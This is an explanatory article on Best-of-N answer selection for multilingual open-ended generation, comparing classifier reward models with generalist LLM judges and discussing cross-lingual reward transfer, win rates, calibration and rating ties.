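# Best-of-N selection for multilingual open-ended generation: generalist LLM judges compared with specialised reward models

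## What is Best-of-N selection, and what can do the selecting?

Best-of-N selection (BoN) improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model generates N answers to one prompt, a scoring procedure scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Researchers also call it repeated sampling or rejection sampling. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify it as test-time scaling, a group of methods that use extra computation when answering and usually leave the model unchanged.

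Most research on Best-of-N selection has dealt with English, and with mathematics and code, where a program can often check whether an answer is right. A program can't check in the same way which of several Japanese cover letters is best, so a model has to judge them. That model can be a specialised reward model, trained only to score answers, or a general-purpose multilingual LLM prompted to judge them.

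### How one model gives several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always leads to the same answer. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A different token early on changes the probabilities of everything after it, so repeated sampling soon produces quite different texts.

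Temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the draws are. The model divides every logit by τ before applying softmax:

p = softmax(logits / τ)

If three possible next tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at τ = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At τ = 0.7 they are about 77%, 18% and 4%, and at τ = 0.3 the first token has about 96%. As τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why papers write greedy decoding as τ = 0.

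For a single answer, greedy decoding is usually better than sampling. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found that it beat sampling on most of the tasks they tried. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Life Gives You Samples*, the main study of multilingual selection, tested two open models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen3 8B, and found that the greedy answer was always at least as good as the average sampled one. Greedy decoding is therefore the baseline that BoN has to beat, and BoN can only beat it by selecting good answers, because a random pick from the samples would do no better on average.

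### Choosing one answer from the pool

In symbols, BoN returns

y* = argmax U(y), over all y in Y

where Y is the candidate pool (the N sampled answers) and U(y) is the utility score of answer y. "Argmax" means the answer with the highest score, as opposed to the score itself. Khairi and colleagues mostly used N = 5, on the grounds that a large production system could plausibly afford five times its normal computation.

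Suppose a user asks in Spanish for a short speech for a grandmother's eightieth birthday, and the model writes five. The selector, which does the choosing, scores them 6.2, 7.9, 4.1, 7.5 and 6.8, and the user receives the second. If the user would have preferred the fourth, the mistake does little harm. But if the third speech switches to English halfway through and the selector mistakenly scores it 8.5, the user receives that one and is worse off than with greedy decoding. BoN can do no better than the best response in the pool, and the selector determines how close it comes. The formula also assumes that separately assigned scores lie on one scale (calibration), which is doubtful for some selectors.

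Human experts could do the scoring, but they are slow and expensive. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining several imperfect scorers, gives this as the reason it and similar systems rely on language models or reward models instead.

A reward model (RM) takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its developers train it on preference data, which show which of two answers someone liked better. Khairi and colleagues used INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, at the time the leading open model on RewardBench, an English-language test of reward models. Much smaller reward models can also be useful. In *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) used one with 2 billion parameters to raise win rates on one multilingual benchmark by up to 35%.

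A generalist LLM judge is an ordinary large language model given the answers and instructions for assessing them. It needs no special training, and by changing the instructions a developer can have it rate an answer from 1 to 10, choose the better of two, or pick the best of five. Khairi and colleagues used Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere that supports 23 languages. Judges of this kind are already common. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use them for tasks ranging from translation and summarisation to content moderation, and according to *Time to REFLECT* (2026), many deployed systems select among candidates by judge score. One drawback is that a 111-billion-parameter judge can easily use more computation than the 8-billion-parameter model whose answers it assesses.

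A specialised judge is a language model that its developers have fine-tuned specifically to write evaluations and verdicts. Like a generalist judge, it produces text. M-Prometheus and mR3 are multilingual examples, and *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) compares a newer judge with both. *mR3* (2025) describes its system as a "reward reasoning" model, so a system with "reward" in its name may do more than output a number.

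Simple rules can also select an answer without a second model. One such rule picks the answer that the generating model gave the highest probability. In tests by Khairi and colleagues, this rule did worse than greedy decoding on open-ended prompts, both in English and in other languages.

### Prompts without an answer key

Selection is easy to check in mathematics. Each problem in MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school problems, has one correct number, so a program can extract the final number from an answer and compare it with the key. Without the key, a selector can still choose the number that most of the samples agree on. Neither method works for open-ended tasks such as writing a birthday speech, because five good speeches may have hardly a sentence in common and the most typical one may not be the best.

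Researchers therefore need some substitute for correctness. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used medical and scientific questions that each came with a list of criteria for a good answer. A judge model scored 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers per question and kept the highest-scoring one, which a different, larger model then graded. The chosen answers beat a single direct answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 with 40. The average quality of the candidates hardly changed as their number grew, so the improvement came from the selection. This is good evidence that a judge can choose well among open-ended answers, but most everyday prompts have no such list of criteria, and the experiment did not compare languages.

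### Win rates, and who awards them

For general open-ended prompts, the usual measure is a win rate, the share of prompts on which a model's answer beats a named opponent's. The procedure comes from Arena-Hard, an English benchmark of 500 difficult questions. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered these from 200,000 questions on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For each question, a strong language model is given an answer from the model under test and one from a fixed baseline model. It writes its own solution first, then marks its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the answers swapped, because their order can influence the verdict.

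Cohere For AI's *m-ArenaHard* extended the benchmark to 23 languages, with 500 prompts in each. Khairi and colleagues ran their final tests on its successor, m-ArenaHard v2.0. They started from the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, kept the 498 that a language-identification program marked as English, and translated those with an in-house model. Every language has the same 498 prompts, which makes comparison simple. However, a Japanese prompt in the set is a translation of something an English-speaking user asked, and it may contain translation errors.

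Khairi and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which answer won each comparison. The opponent was either the same model's greedy answer or an answer from Google's stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash. In languages other than English, Aya Expanse 8B's greedy answers won 25.8% of comparisons with Gemini. A selector that raised this to 30.8% would have a win rate gain of 5 percentage points. When the opponent is the greedy answer, a positive gain means that the selected answers win more often than they lose.

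The selector chooses which answer the user sees. The grader, which awards the wins, is used afterwards in an experiment to measure how good that choice was. In this study, the selector was Command A or INF-ORM, and the grader was GPT-4o. Using separate models matters because a selector would naturally rate its own choices highly. A separate grader can still be biased. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (LMSYS, 2024) warned that LLM graders may favour long answers and answers from their own model family.

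A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the opponent and the grader. The mR3 study also used m-ArenaHard v2.0, but with GPT-4.1-mini as grader, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of Khairi and colleagues. Win rates also vary by language. *JudgeArena* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B's win rate on localised versions of the same prompts was 58% in Chinese but 42% in Arabic and Polish.

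### Why the choice matters more outside English

A selector has more to win, and more to lose, when the candidates differ widely in quality. Khairi and colleagues measured this with two quantities they call hope and risk. Let r be a quality score, ŷ the greedy answer, y⁺ the best answer in the pool and y⁻ the worst. Then

hope = (r(y⁺) − r(ŷ)) / r(ŷ)

risk = (r(y⁻) − r(ŷ)) / r(ŷ)

If the greedy answer scores 2.0 and the pool runs from 1.0 to 3.0, hope is +50% and risk is −50%. Hope is what a perfect selector would gain over greedy decoding, and risk is what the worst possible selector would lose. For open-ended prompts the scores came from an in-house multilingual reward model, separate from both the selectors and the grader. With five answers per prompt from Aya Expanse 8B, the averages were:

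| Languages | Temperature | Hope | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3 | +30.6% | −41.8% |
| English | 0.7 | +38.8% | −51.5% |
| Six others | 0.3 | +49.7% | −52.5% |
| Six others | 0.7 | +55.5% | −65.3% |

The six languages other than English are French, German, Japanese, Russian, Simplified Chinese and Spanish, all of which have plenty of training text. At both temperatures, the quality of the sampled answers ranges further above and below that of the greedy answer in these languages than in English.

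These percentages need care because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and the same spread looks larger when the greedy score is small. If greedy answers score lower outside English, dividing by the greedy score would produce part of the gap. The effect of temperature is perhaps more informative. Going from 0.3 to 0.7 added 8.2 points of hope and 9.7 of risk in English, compared with 5.9 of hope and 12.8 of risk in the other languages. The raw scores follow the same pattern, with average quality holding up at high temperatures in English but falling sooner in the other languages. In Japanese, the best answer in the pool also began to get worse earlier. Khairi and colleagues suggest that a model's answers hold up at high temperatures on the kinds of input most common in its training. On the MGSM maths problems, however, risk at 0.7 was almost identical in English and the other languages,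 so the extra risk seems to depend on the task too.

*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), a small study on a different subject, points to the same conclusion. It compared models' numerical ratings at temperatures 1.0 and 0.6. The ratings moved by 0.53 on average in English and by 0.73 to 0.87 in Russian, Romanian and Hungarian. These shifts measure stability and have no direct bearing on quality.

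Adding the greedy answer to the pool protects against bad samples and takes little extra compute. If the samples turn out badly, the selector can still choose the answer the user would have received anyway. Khairi and colleagues call this hedged sampling, and their pool has four answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 plus the greedy answer. They tested it with Minimum Bayes Risk (MBR) selection, in which a judge compares the candidates with one another and the one that does best on average wins. Outside English, hedging added 1.73 points to the win rate gain over greedy decoding, compared with sampling all five answers at 0.7. Sampling the five answers at a mixture of temperatures added 8.8 points in English but only 1.4 in other languages.

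The 1.73-point gain is small for an experiment of this size and could be due to chance. The standard error for each model in each language was about 6 points, and averaging over two models and six languages would reduce it to roughly 1.7 at best. Firmer evidence that the greedy answer is a serious candidate comes from MBR selection, which picked it about 35% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from a random choice among five. The share stayed between 31% and 39% for both models in all seven languages, including English at around 37%. MBR may have picked the greedy answer partly because it was typical, not only because it was good, since MBR tends to favour candidates that resemble the rest of the pool, and a greedy answer probably does.

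## How does a reward model score an answer, and does it work outside English?

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model by replacing its final layer. The original layer converts the model's internal state (a long list of numbers representing the text so far) into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The replacement, called a score head, converts this state into a single number. Researchers call the result a classifier reward model, to distinguish it from models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

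To score an answer, the reward model processes the prompt and answer as one text. The score head then computes the score from the internal state at the last token, the only point at which the model has processed the whole answer.

### Learning from pairs

The training data are preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt x, an answer a that a person or another model preferred, and a rejected answer b. Nobody has to say how good either answer is in absolute terms. To turn such pairs into scores, developers use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

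P(a beats b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Here r is the score, and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Hugging Face's *INF Outcome Reward Model* reports scores for two answers to a word problem. Tom has 20 oranges, gives away 5, buys 3 and divides the rest equally among himself and four friends. One answer correctly gives 3.6 oranges each, and the reward model scores it 4.97. The other leaves Tom out of the division, gives 4.5 oranges each, and scores 2.89. The gap is 2.08, so the formula gives the correct answer an 89% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.12.

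If the scores had been reversed, the probability would have been 11% and the loss 2.20. Training would also have pushed about eight times as hard to change the gap, because the strength of the push is one minus the probability. Pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect.

### Why scores compare only within a prompt

Suppose someone adds an amount c(x) to every score, where c(x) can differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for all answers to one prompt. The difference between two answers is then

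(r(x,a) + c(x)) − (r(x,b) + c(x)) = r(x,a) − r(x,b)

Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, because the amount cancels out. With 100 added to each, the orange answers would score 104.97 and 102.89, and the better one would still have an 89% chance of being preferred.

Training on pairs therefore doesn't give different prompts a common zero point. An answer to the orange problem that scores 5 isn't necessarily better than a birthday speech that scores 3. This is why the zero point behind the hope and risk percentages is arbitrary.

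Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so it is unaffected if a reward model scores all answers to one prompt higher or lower than answers to another. A reward model could score every answer to a Japanese prompt two points lower than an equally good answer to an English one and still choose equally well in both languages. Selection depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling them all would change the preference probabilities and the training loss, but not which candidate scores highest.

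A reward model's bias can change which answer is selected if it raises some candidates' scores more than others. If the model gives extra credit for length, the longest of five speeches may win without being the best. If it gives extra credit for English text, a Japanese candidate that switches to English halfway through has an advantage over four that stay in Japanese.

The cancellation also depends on training with pairs. Some developers instead train on single answers that people have labelled good or bad, and then adding a constant to every score changes the loss. But training with pairs directly rewards the model for putting separately scored answers to the same prompt in the right order, which is what BoN requires. Only experiments can show how well a given model does this, particularly in a language that its preference data hardly covered.

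### INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B

The reward model in the study by Khairi and colleagues has a slightly modified loss. Its developers, Minghao Yang, Chao Qu and Xiaoyu Tan, started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, and trained it on about 80,000 preference pairs from a largely English collection called Skywork. They had GPT-4o rate how much better the preferred answer in each pair was: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. This magnitude, d, multiplies the loss:

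loss = −α · d · log σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

where α is a constant. The developers got better results after changing the values of d from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3 and 10, so that a clear-cut pair counts ten times as much as a close one. An amount that depends only on the prompt still cancels, since the loss still contains nothing but the difference between the scores.

They also gave the model a score head with two layers instead of the usual one, and averaged the weights of two separately trained versions. According to the Hugging Face model card, the two versions scored 94.3 and 94.4 on RewardBench, and the averaged model scored 95.1.

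GPT-4o also decided the wins in Khairi and colleagues' experiments, so INF-ORM had learned partly from the model that later graded it. The preference pairs may have tilted it further towards answers that GPT models prefer. On its Hugging Face page, NVIDIA compared its reward model with one trained on an earlier version of the Skywork data. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other where humans had supplied the correct verdicts, but NVIDIA's trailed by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had supplied them. NVIDIA was explaining a rival's lead, so it had an interest in the result. Any such tilt would help INF-ORM when GPT-4o is the grader, and would make it harder for an LLM judge to beat.

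INF-ORM's language coverage is less favourable. Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists eight supported languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Three of the seven languages that Khairi and colleagues tested (Japanese, Russian and Simplified Chinese) are not on that list. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more languages than it supports, but Microsoft's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct* lists use in the unsupported languages as out of scope unless a developer fine-tunes the model for them.

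INF-ORM still improved results outside English. In development tests with five candidates, the answers it chose gained 7.0 points over greedy decoding in other languages and 6.4 in English. Khairi and colleagues suspect this is because its base model is multilingual.

### Choosing answers in another language

The idea of using a reward model in a language other than the one it learned from is older than INF-ORM. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained separate reward models on human ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They then used each one to choose the best of 64 summaries in all six languages. The opponent was the same summarising model without selection, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. With Google's PaLM-2-L as grader, the win rates were:

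| Language of the summaries | Reward model trained on that language | Reward model trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% |

In all five languages, the English reward model did better than the one trained on that language. Other combinations were less successful. When the Vietnamese reward model chose German summaries, the win rate was 46.5%, worse than not selecting at all.

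Human graders' results were less striking. They assessed only English and Spanish texts, with 100 examples for each combination of reward model and language. For Spanish summaries, the English reward model reached 67.4% and the Spanish one 69.0%. For open-ended dialogue in Spanish, the figures were 52.0% and 56.4%. With 100 comparisons the standard error is about 5 points, so the differences between the two models could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between 52.0% and 50%. The English reward model's figure for Spanish dialogue was 58.0% with GPT-4 as the grader and 65.0% with PaLM-2-L. The evidence that an English reward model can improve outputs in other languages is good for summaries but weaker for dialogue. The claim that English preference data are better than a language's own rests mainly on LLM graders.

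These were small models by current standards, and the summarisation ratings were of the good-or-bad kind. In *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, Gupta and Srikumar tested selection with more recent models. They used two reward models trained only on English preferences, one with 8 billion parameters (URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B) and one with 2 billion (GRM-Gemma-2B). These chose among 5 to 100 answers from each of six models in the Qwen, Llama and Aya families. The prompts came from two sets:

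- the Aya Evaluation Suite, a set of open-ended, culturally grounded prompts, in nine languages including Hindi, Punjabi and Telugu
- m-ArenaHard, in seven languages including Arabic, Czech and Japanese

For comparison, they also selected answers by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. The answer with the lowest perplexity is roughly the most fluent one.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each selected answer with a single sampled answer. The reported gain is the win rate minus the loss rate, so a gain of 35 points with no ties means winning 67.5% of comparisons. Selecting from 100 candidates with the 2-billion-parameter reward model produced gains of more than 20 points for all six generating models, and more than 35 for the two Llama models. Gains were substantial with 5 candidates and began to level off at around 25. The larger reward model did worse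 in at least one case, barely improving Qwen-2.5 72B's answers.

A single sampled answer is an easier baseline to beat than a greedily decoded one, so these gains are not comparable with those of Khairi and colleagues. These gains are also averaged over languages, including English, so a strong result in English or Portuguese could hide a weak one in Telugu.

On the Aya prompts, choosing answers by perplexity and choosing them with reward models both helped, which suggests that picking the most fluent answer would have achieved part of what the reward models did. On m-ArenaHard, perplexity often made the answers worse and only the reward models gave consistent improvements, so the English preference data must have supplied something beyond fluency there. Gupta and Srikumar point out, however, that m-ArenaHard leans heavily towards mathematics and programming, and that reward models get a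 lot of training on both.

### English originals against translations

A developer who wants a Korean reward model could collect Korean preferences, which is expensive, or translate English ones. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested whether translating is worthwhile. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version, so that only the language differed.

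The test was accuracy, meaning the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The pairs came from their own translations of RewardBench, which cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The table shows how many points the English reward model was ahead of the one trained on the test language:

| Test language | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B, chat only |
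|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +3.2 | +0.9 | +2.2 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.6 | −4.7 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | +2.8 | +1.1 | −12.9 |

With the 3-billion-parameter models, reward models trained on English scored highest on average in every case. With the 7-billion-parameter model, their lead almost disappeared, and the best reward model for Chinese was trained on Spanish. It scored 73.2%, against 70.7% for the one trained on English.

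The averages also hide a large difference between kinds of task. In Chinese, the English version of the Llama model was 26.7 points ahead on reasoning but 14.0 behind on ordinary chat, where its accuracy of 54.7% was little better than guessing. Without the reasoning category, both 3-billion-parameter English models would have been behind in Chinese overall. Yet both were ahead on the harder chat pairs, so they are not generally unable to judge Chinese conversation. But ordinary chat is the category closest to a request for a birthday speech, and a good average score is weak evidence of accuracy there.

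The models trained on other languages were also at a disadvantage because their training data was machine-translated, while the English model's was original. The experiment shows that translating English preferences brings little benefit, but it didn't test how well a reward model would do if trained on Korean speakers' preferences about Korean answers.

A reward model's accuracy on pairs is an imperfect guide to how well it selects answers. Wu and colleagues ranked their reward models by accuracy and by how much they improved summaries, and the two rankings barely agreed (a rank correlation of 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their English dialogue model was correct on 68.4% of Spanish pairs, only slightly more than the 68.1% achieved by a simple rule based on length.

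Hong and colleagues also tested their reward models by using them to select training data. They sampled four answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the Qwen model on those pairs. When the English reward model picked the answers, win rates against GPT-4-Turbo rose by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. The reward models trained on the other languages did no better in any of the four languages and matched it only in Chinese.

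### Why it carries over

The simplest explanation is that much of what makes an answer good has little to do with language. A correct and well-organised English answer will usually remain so when translated into Spanish. A reward model built on a multilingual base model can process both, so what it learned from one should apply to the other. Wu and colleagues start from this assumption but expect it to hold less well for tasks that depend on culture. One example is how formally to address a grandmother, since translating the right English answer into Japanese would not give the right Japanese answer.

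Hong and colleagues offer a more technical explanation for why English works better than other languages. They gave their reward models the same passage in five languages and compared the internal states. If those states all point in nearly the same direction, the model has stopped distinguishing between the languages. To measure this they stacked the five states into a matrix and calculated

f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₅)

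where the σs are the matrix's singular values in descending order (nothing to do with the function σ above). A value near 1 means that a single direction accounts for almost everything. Training on English left f closest to its value in the original model, and training on Korean raised it most. On this account, English preference data do the least damage to the knowledge of languages that the base model already has. The evidence is a correlation across a handful of models, though, and the machine-translated data could have caused both the collapse and the lower accuracy.

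*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* trains a reward model on preferences in the source language and adds a second loss that makes the model represent the source and target languages more similarly. Accuracy in the target language rose from 62.1% to 66.1%, so making languages more alike inside the model is not always harmful. The effect may depend on whether the model loses the differences between good and bad answers along with those between languages.

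Wu and colleagues suggest another reason why a foreign reward model sometimes beats a native one. A reward model learns accidental patterns from its training data, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain certain words. The words a Spanish reward model overrates will appear often in Spanish candidates, so one of the 64 may win because of them, whereas the words an English reward model overrates will rarely appear there. They found that word counts alone predicted a reward model's scores better in its own language than in others, but the difference was tiny (an R² of 0.65 against 0.63), so this is at best a small part of the explanation.

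### Where it weakens, and multilingual reward models

Even when transfer works, reward models are less accurate outside English. Hong and colleagues compared ArmoRM-8B, an established classifier reward model, with GPT-4o as a judge. In English, ArmoRM-8B scored 90.4% and GPT-4o scored 86.7%. The two were about level in Spanish and Italian, and GPT-4o led by 3.7 points in Korean and 2.5 in Chinese. Khairi and colleagues chose INF-ORM for its leading position on an English leaderboard, which therefore does not guarantee that it will beat a generalist judge in Korean.

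The biggest gap in the evidence concerns languages with little training text. Wu and colleagues studied only relatively well-resourced languages and warn that others may behave differently. Gupta and Srikumar included Punjabi and Telugu, but their headline figures average over all nine languages. They also found that the best selector varied by language. For answers from the Qwen models, a Gemma-based perplexity selector worked better in Hindi and a Llama-based one worked better in Arabic.

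Training a reward model on several languages seems to help modestly outside English. *mR3* compares its reasoning reward models, trained on 72 languages, with an English-only predecessor called R3. On MM-Eval, a test in 18 languages, the multilingual models scored 4.8 points higher at 8 billion parameters and 2.0 points higher at 14 billion. The 14-billion model scored only 0.2 points lower than R3 on the English RewardBench. However, mR3 also had far more training examples (100,000 against at most 14,000), so the gains may not come only from the added languages.

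Gupta and Srikumar avoided multilingual reward models because the best open ones had around 27 billion parameters, too many for a model that has to score dozens of candidates per prompt. Smaller ones have since become competitive. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, scored answers with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and found that this 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the earlier baselines on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into 23 languages.

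## Are an LLM judge's separate ratings on a common scale?

A generalist LLM judge rates an answer by writing a number as text, since it has no score head. The developer's prompt contains an instruction to act as an evaluator, the user's request, one answer, and usually a rubric, which is a list of qualities to look for. The prompt ends with a request for a whole number, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. A program extracts that number and uses it as the utility score. The judge rates each candidate in a separate prompt, without access to the others.

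*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used a typical prompt of this kind, with instructions to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and to reply with a single integer from 0 to 100 and no explanation. The prompt doesn't explain how an answer worth 80 differs from one worth 85. Some rubrics describe each level, but the judge still has to apply the description afresh every time. A teacher marking five essays can lower the first mark after reading the fourth, but an LLM judge can't, because it keeps no memory of the other ratings.

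Unlike a reward model, a generalist judge hasn't been specifically trained to give better answers higher scores when it rates each answer separately, so whether its ratings are comparable is an open question for each judge.

### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for at least three different properties, and a judge can have one without the others.

In one sense, a judge is calibrated if its average rating matches that of people or another trusted standard. If both people and the judge give a system's answers a mean of 7.0, the judge meets this standard even if many of its individual ratings are wrong. This kind of calibration is the one that matters when comparing whole systems. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had a cheap judge rate answers from five LLM configurations to 4,961 prompts. The raw averages were so far off that their 95% confidence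 intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, yet they put pairs of configurations in the right order 90.9% of the time. After the researchers adjusted the ratings to match a small set of trusted labels, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

Calibration can also mean that ratings are comparable across prompts or languages, so that a Japanese cover letter rated 8 is as good as an English one rated 8. A company needs this if it wants to send every answer rated below 6 to a human editor, whatever the language.

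The remaining property is that the better of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher rating. Khairi and colleagues write that BoN needs a scorer that rates answers "on a common scale even if scored independently". Choosing among five birthday speeches only requires a scale common to those five.

A judge that marks every Hindi answer one point too low is badly calibrated on average and across languages, but the error doesn't change how it ranks answers to the same Hindi prompt. The same is true of a reward model. Biases towards particular candidates, random noise, and ties from rounding scores to whole numbers can still affect which answer is selected.

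Correcting a judge's averages does little to help selection. The usual correction fits a curve that predicts the trusted labels from the raw ratings. As long as the curve rises, the candidate with the highest raw rating still ranks first. When Landesberg applied such a correction to five judges, the overall correlation with the reference scores rose by 23% on average, but the quality of the selected answers hardly changed.

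### What rounding does to five speeches

Suppose five speeches have true qualities of 3.6, 4.4, 3.9, 4.1 and 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. A judge with no bias or noise that can only give whole numbers would rate them 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. Four speeches tie for first, so the program has to pick one at random.

Those four average 4.0. A random pick from the whole pool would average 3.74, and the best speech has a quality of 4.4. Recovery, the share of the possible gain that the selector captures, is therefore

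recovery = (4.0 − 3.74) / (4.4 − 3.74) = 0.26 / 0.66 ≈ 39%

This judge made no mistake beyond rounding, and it lost more than half of what selection could have gained. The table shows how other errors would affect the same pool:

| Judge | Ratings | Expected quality of the choice | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, but rounds | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4.0 | 39% |
| 0.2 points too generous | 4, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4.4 | 100% |
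| 1 point too generous | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.0 | 39% |
| 2 points too generous | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3.74 | 0% |
| 1 extra point for the first speech only | 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3.6 | −21% |

A judge's fixed leniency towards a language cancels out exactly only if the judge can give any number. If ratings must be whole numbers no higher than 5, leniency changes which answers tie. Being 0.2 points too generous helps here because it lifts the best speech from a 4 to a 5. Being two points too generous gives every speech a 5, which erases their order.

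If the judge gives extra credit only to the first speech, perhaps because it is the longest, the result is worse than a random choice. Noise can do the same in a single pool. Over many pools, noise sometimes helps, but it lowers recovery on average.

A finer scale would solve the problem in this example. If the qualities were doubled to fit a scale from 1 to 10, the rounded ratings would be 7, 9, 8, 8 and 5, and the best speech would win outright. But this only works if the judge uses the extra numbers.

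### A judge that looks better than it selects

Landesberg measured how much separate ratings lose in practice, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each had four candidate answers. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge rated each answer separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with a stored reference score for every answer. The results were:

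| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with reference scores, all answers together | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers to one prompt with the same rating | 67% |
| Correct order when the ratings differed | 67.6% |
| Best answer chosen (25% by chance) | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

The judge's choices captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, although its correlation of 0.47 might persuade a developer that it is good enough to use. To calculate the correlation within prompts, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average rating from its four ratings, did the same with the reference scores, and correlated the differences.

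The two correlations can differ widely. Suppose an easy prompt has answers worth 9 and 8, a hard prompt has answers worth 3 and 2, and a judge rates them 8, 9, 2 and 3. Across all four answers, its ratings have a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, because it correctly rates the answers to the easy prompt higher. But it reverses the order within each prompt, so it would pick the worse answer both times.

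The problem was milder in Landesberg's data, where differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's ratings. Much of the agreement between the judge and the reference scores was therefore about which prompts had received good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt. A judge can rank whole systems well and still select badly because its errors average out over thousands of prompts, while the choice for any one prompt is subject to the full error.

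The correlation within prompts gives a rough prediction of recovery. Suppose that true quality O and the judge's rating S both follow a standard bell curve, with

S = ρO + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where ρ is their correlation and Z is independent noise. An answer with rating S then has an expected quality of ρS. Because O and S have the same distribution, the highest of four ratings is on average as far above the mean as the highest of four true qualities. The chosen answer's expected quality is therefore ρ times that of the best answer, and recovery equals ρ. A correlation of 0.27 would give 27%, a little more than the 21.0% that Landesberg found. Ties probably explain part of the gap. They may also have lowered the 0.27 itself, so the six-point gap doesn't measure their full cost.

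### Why so many ratings tie

The judge could choose any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. Landesberg's own calculation suggests that this coarseness is a small part of the problem, though the paper describes it as an important bottleneck. With the judge's noise held constant, recovery fell from 57.6% on a continuous scale to 54.9% with 20 levels, 51.1% with 10 and 40.8% with 5.

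The bigger problem seems to be how unevenly the judge used those levels. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) examined a public sample of ratings from the same project. The judge gave exactly 85 out of 100 to 61% of 480 answers that also had reference scores. At that rate, two answers picked at random would both get 85 about 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61), and answers to the same prompt are likely to tie more often because they are similar. The judge gave 85 or more to 86% of the answers, while only 48% had reference scores that high.

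Sood also compared 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The judge's ratings tied in 23 pairs and put 22 of the other 26 in the right order, an accuracy of 84.6%. In 18 of those 26 pairs, one answer came from a model told to confuse and mislead the user, and the judge ordered all 18 correctly. The other 8 pairs compared ordinary answers, and the judge was right in 4, no better than chance. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the judge can spot a terrible answer and has trouble ranking ordinary ones.

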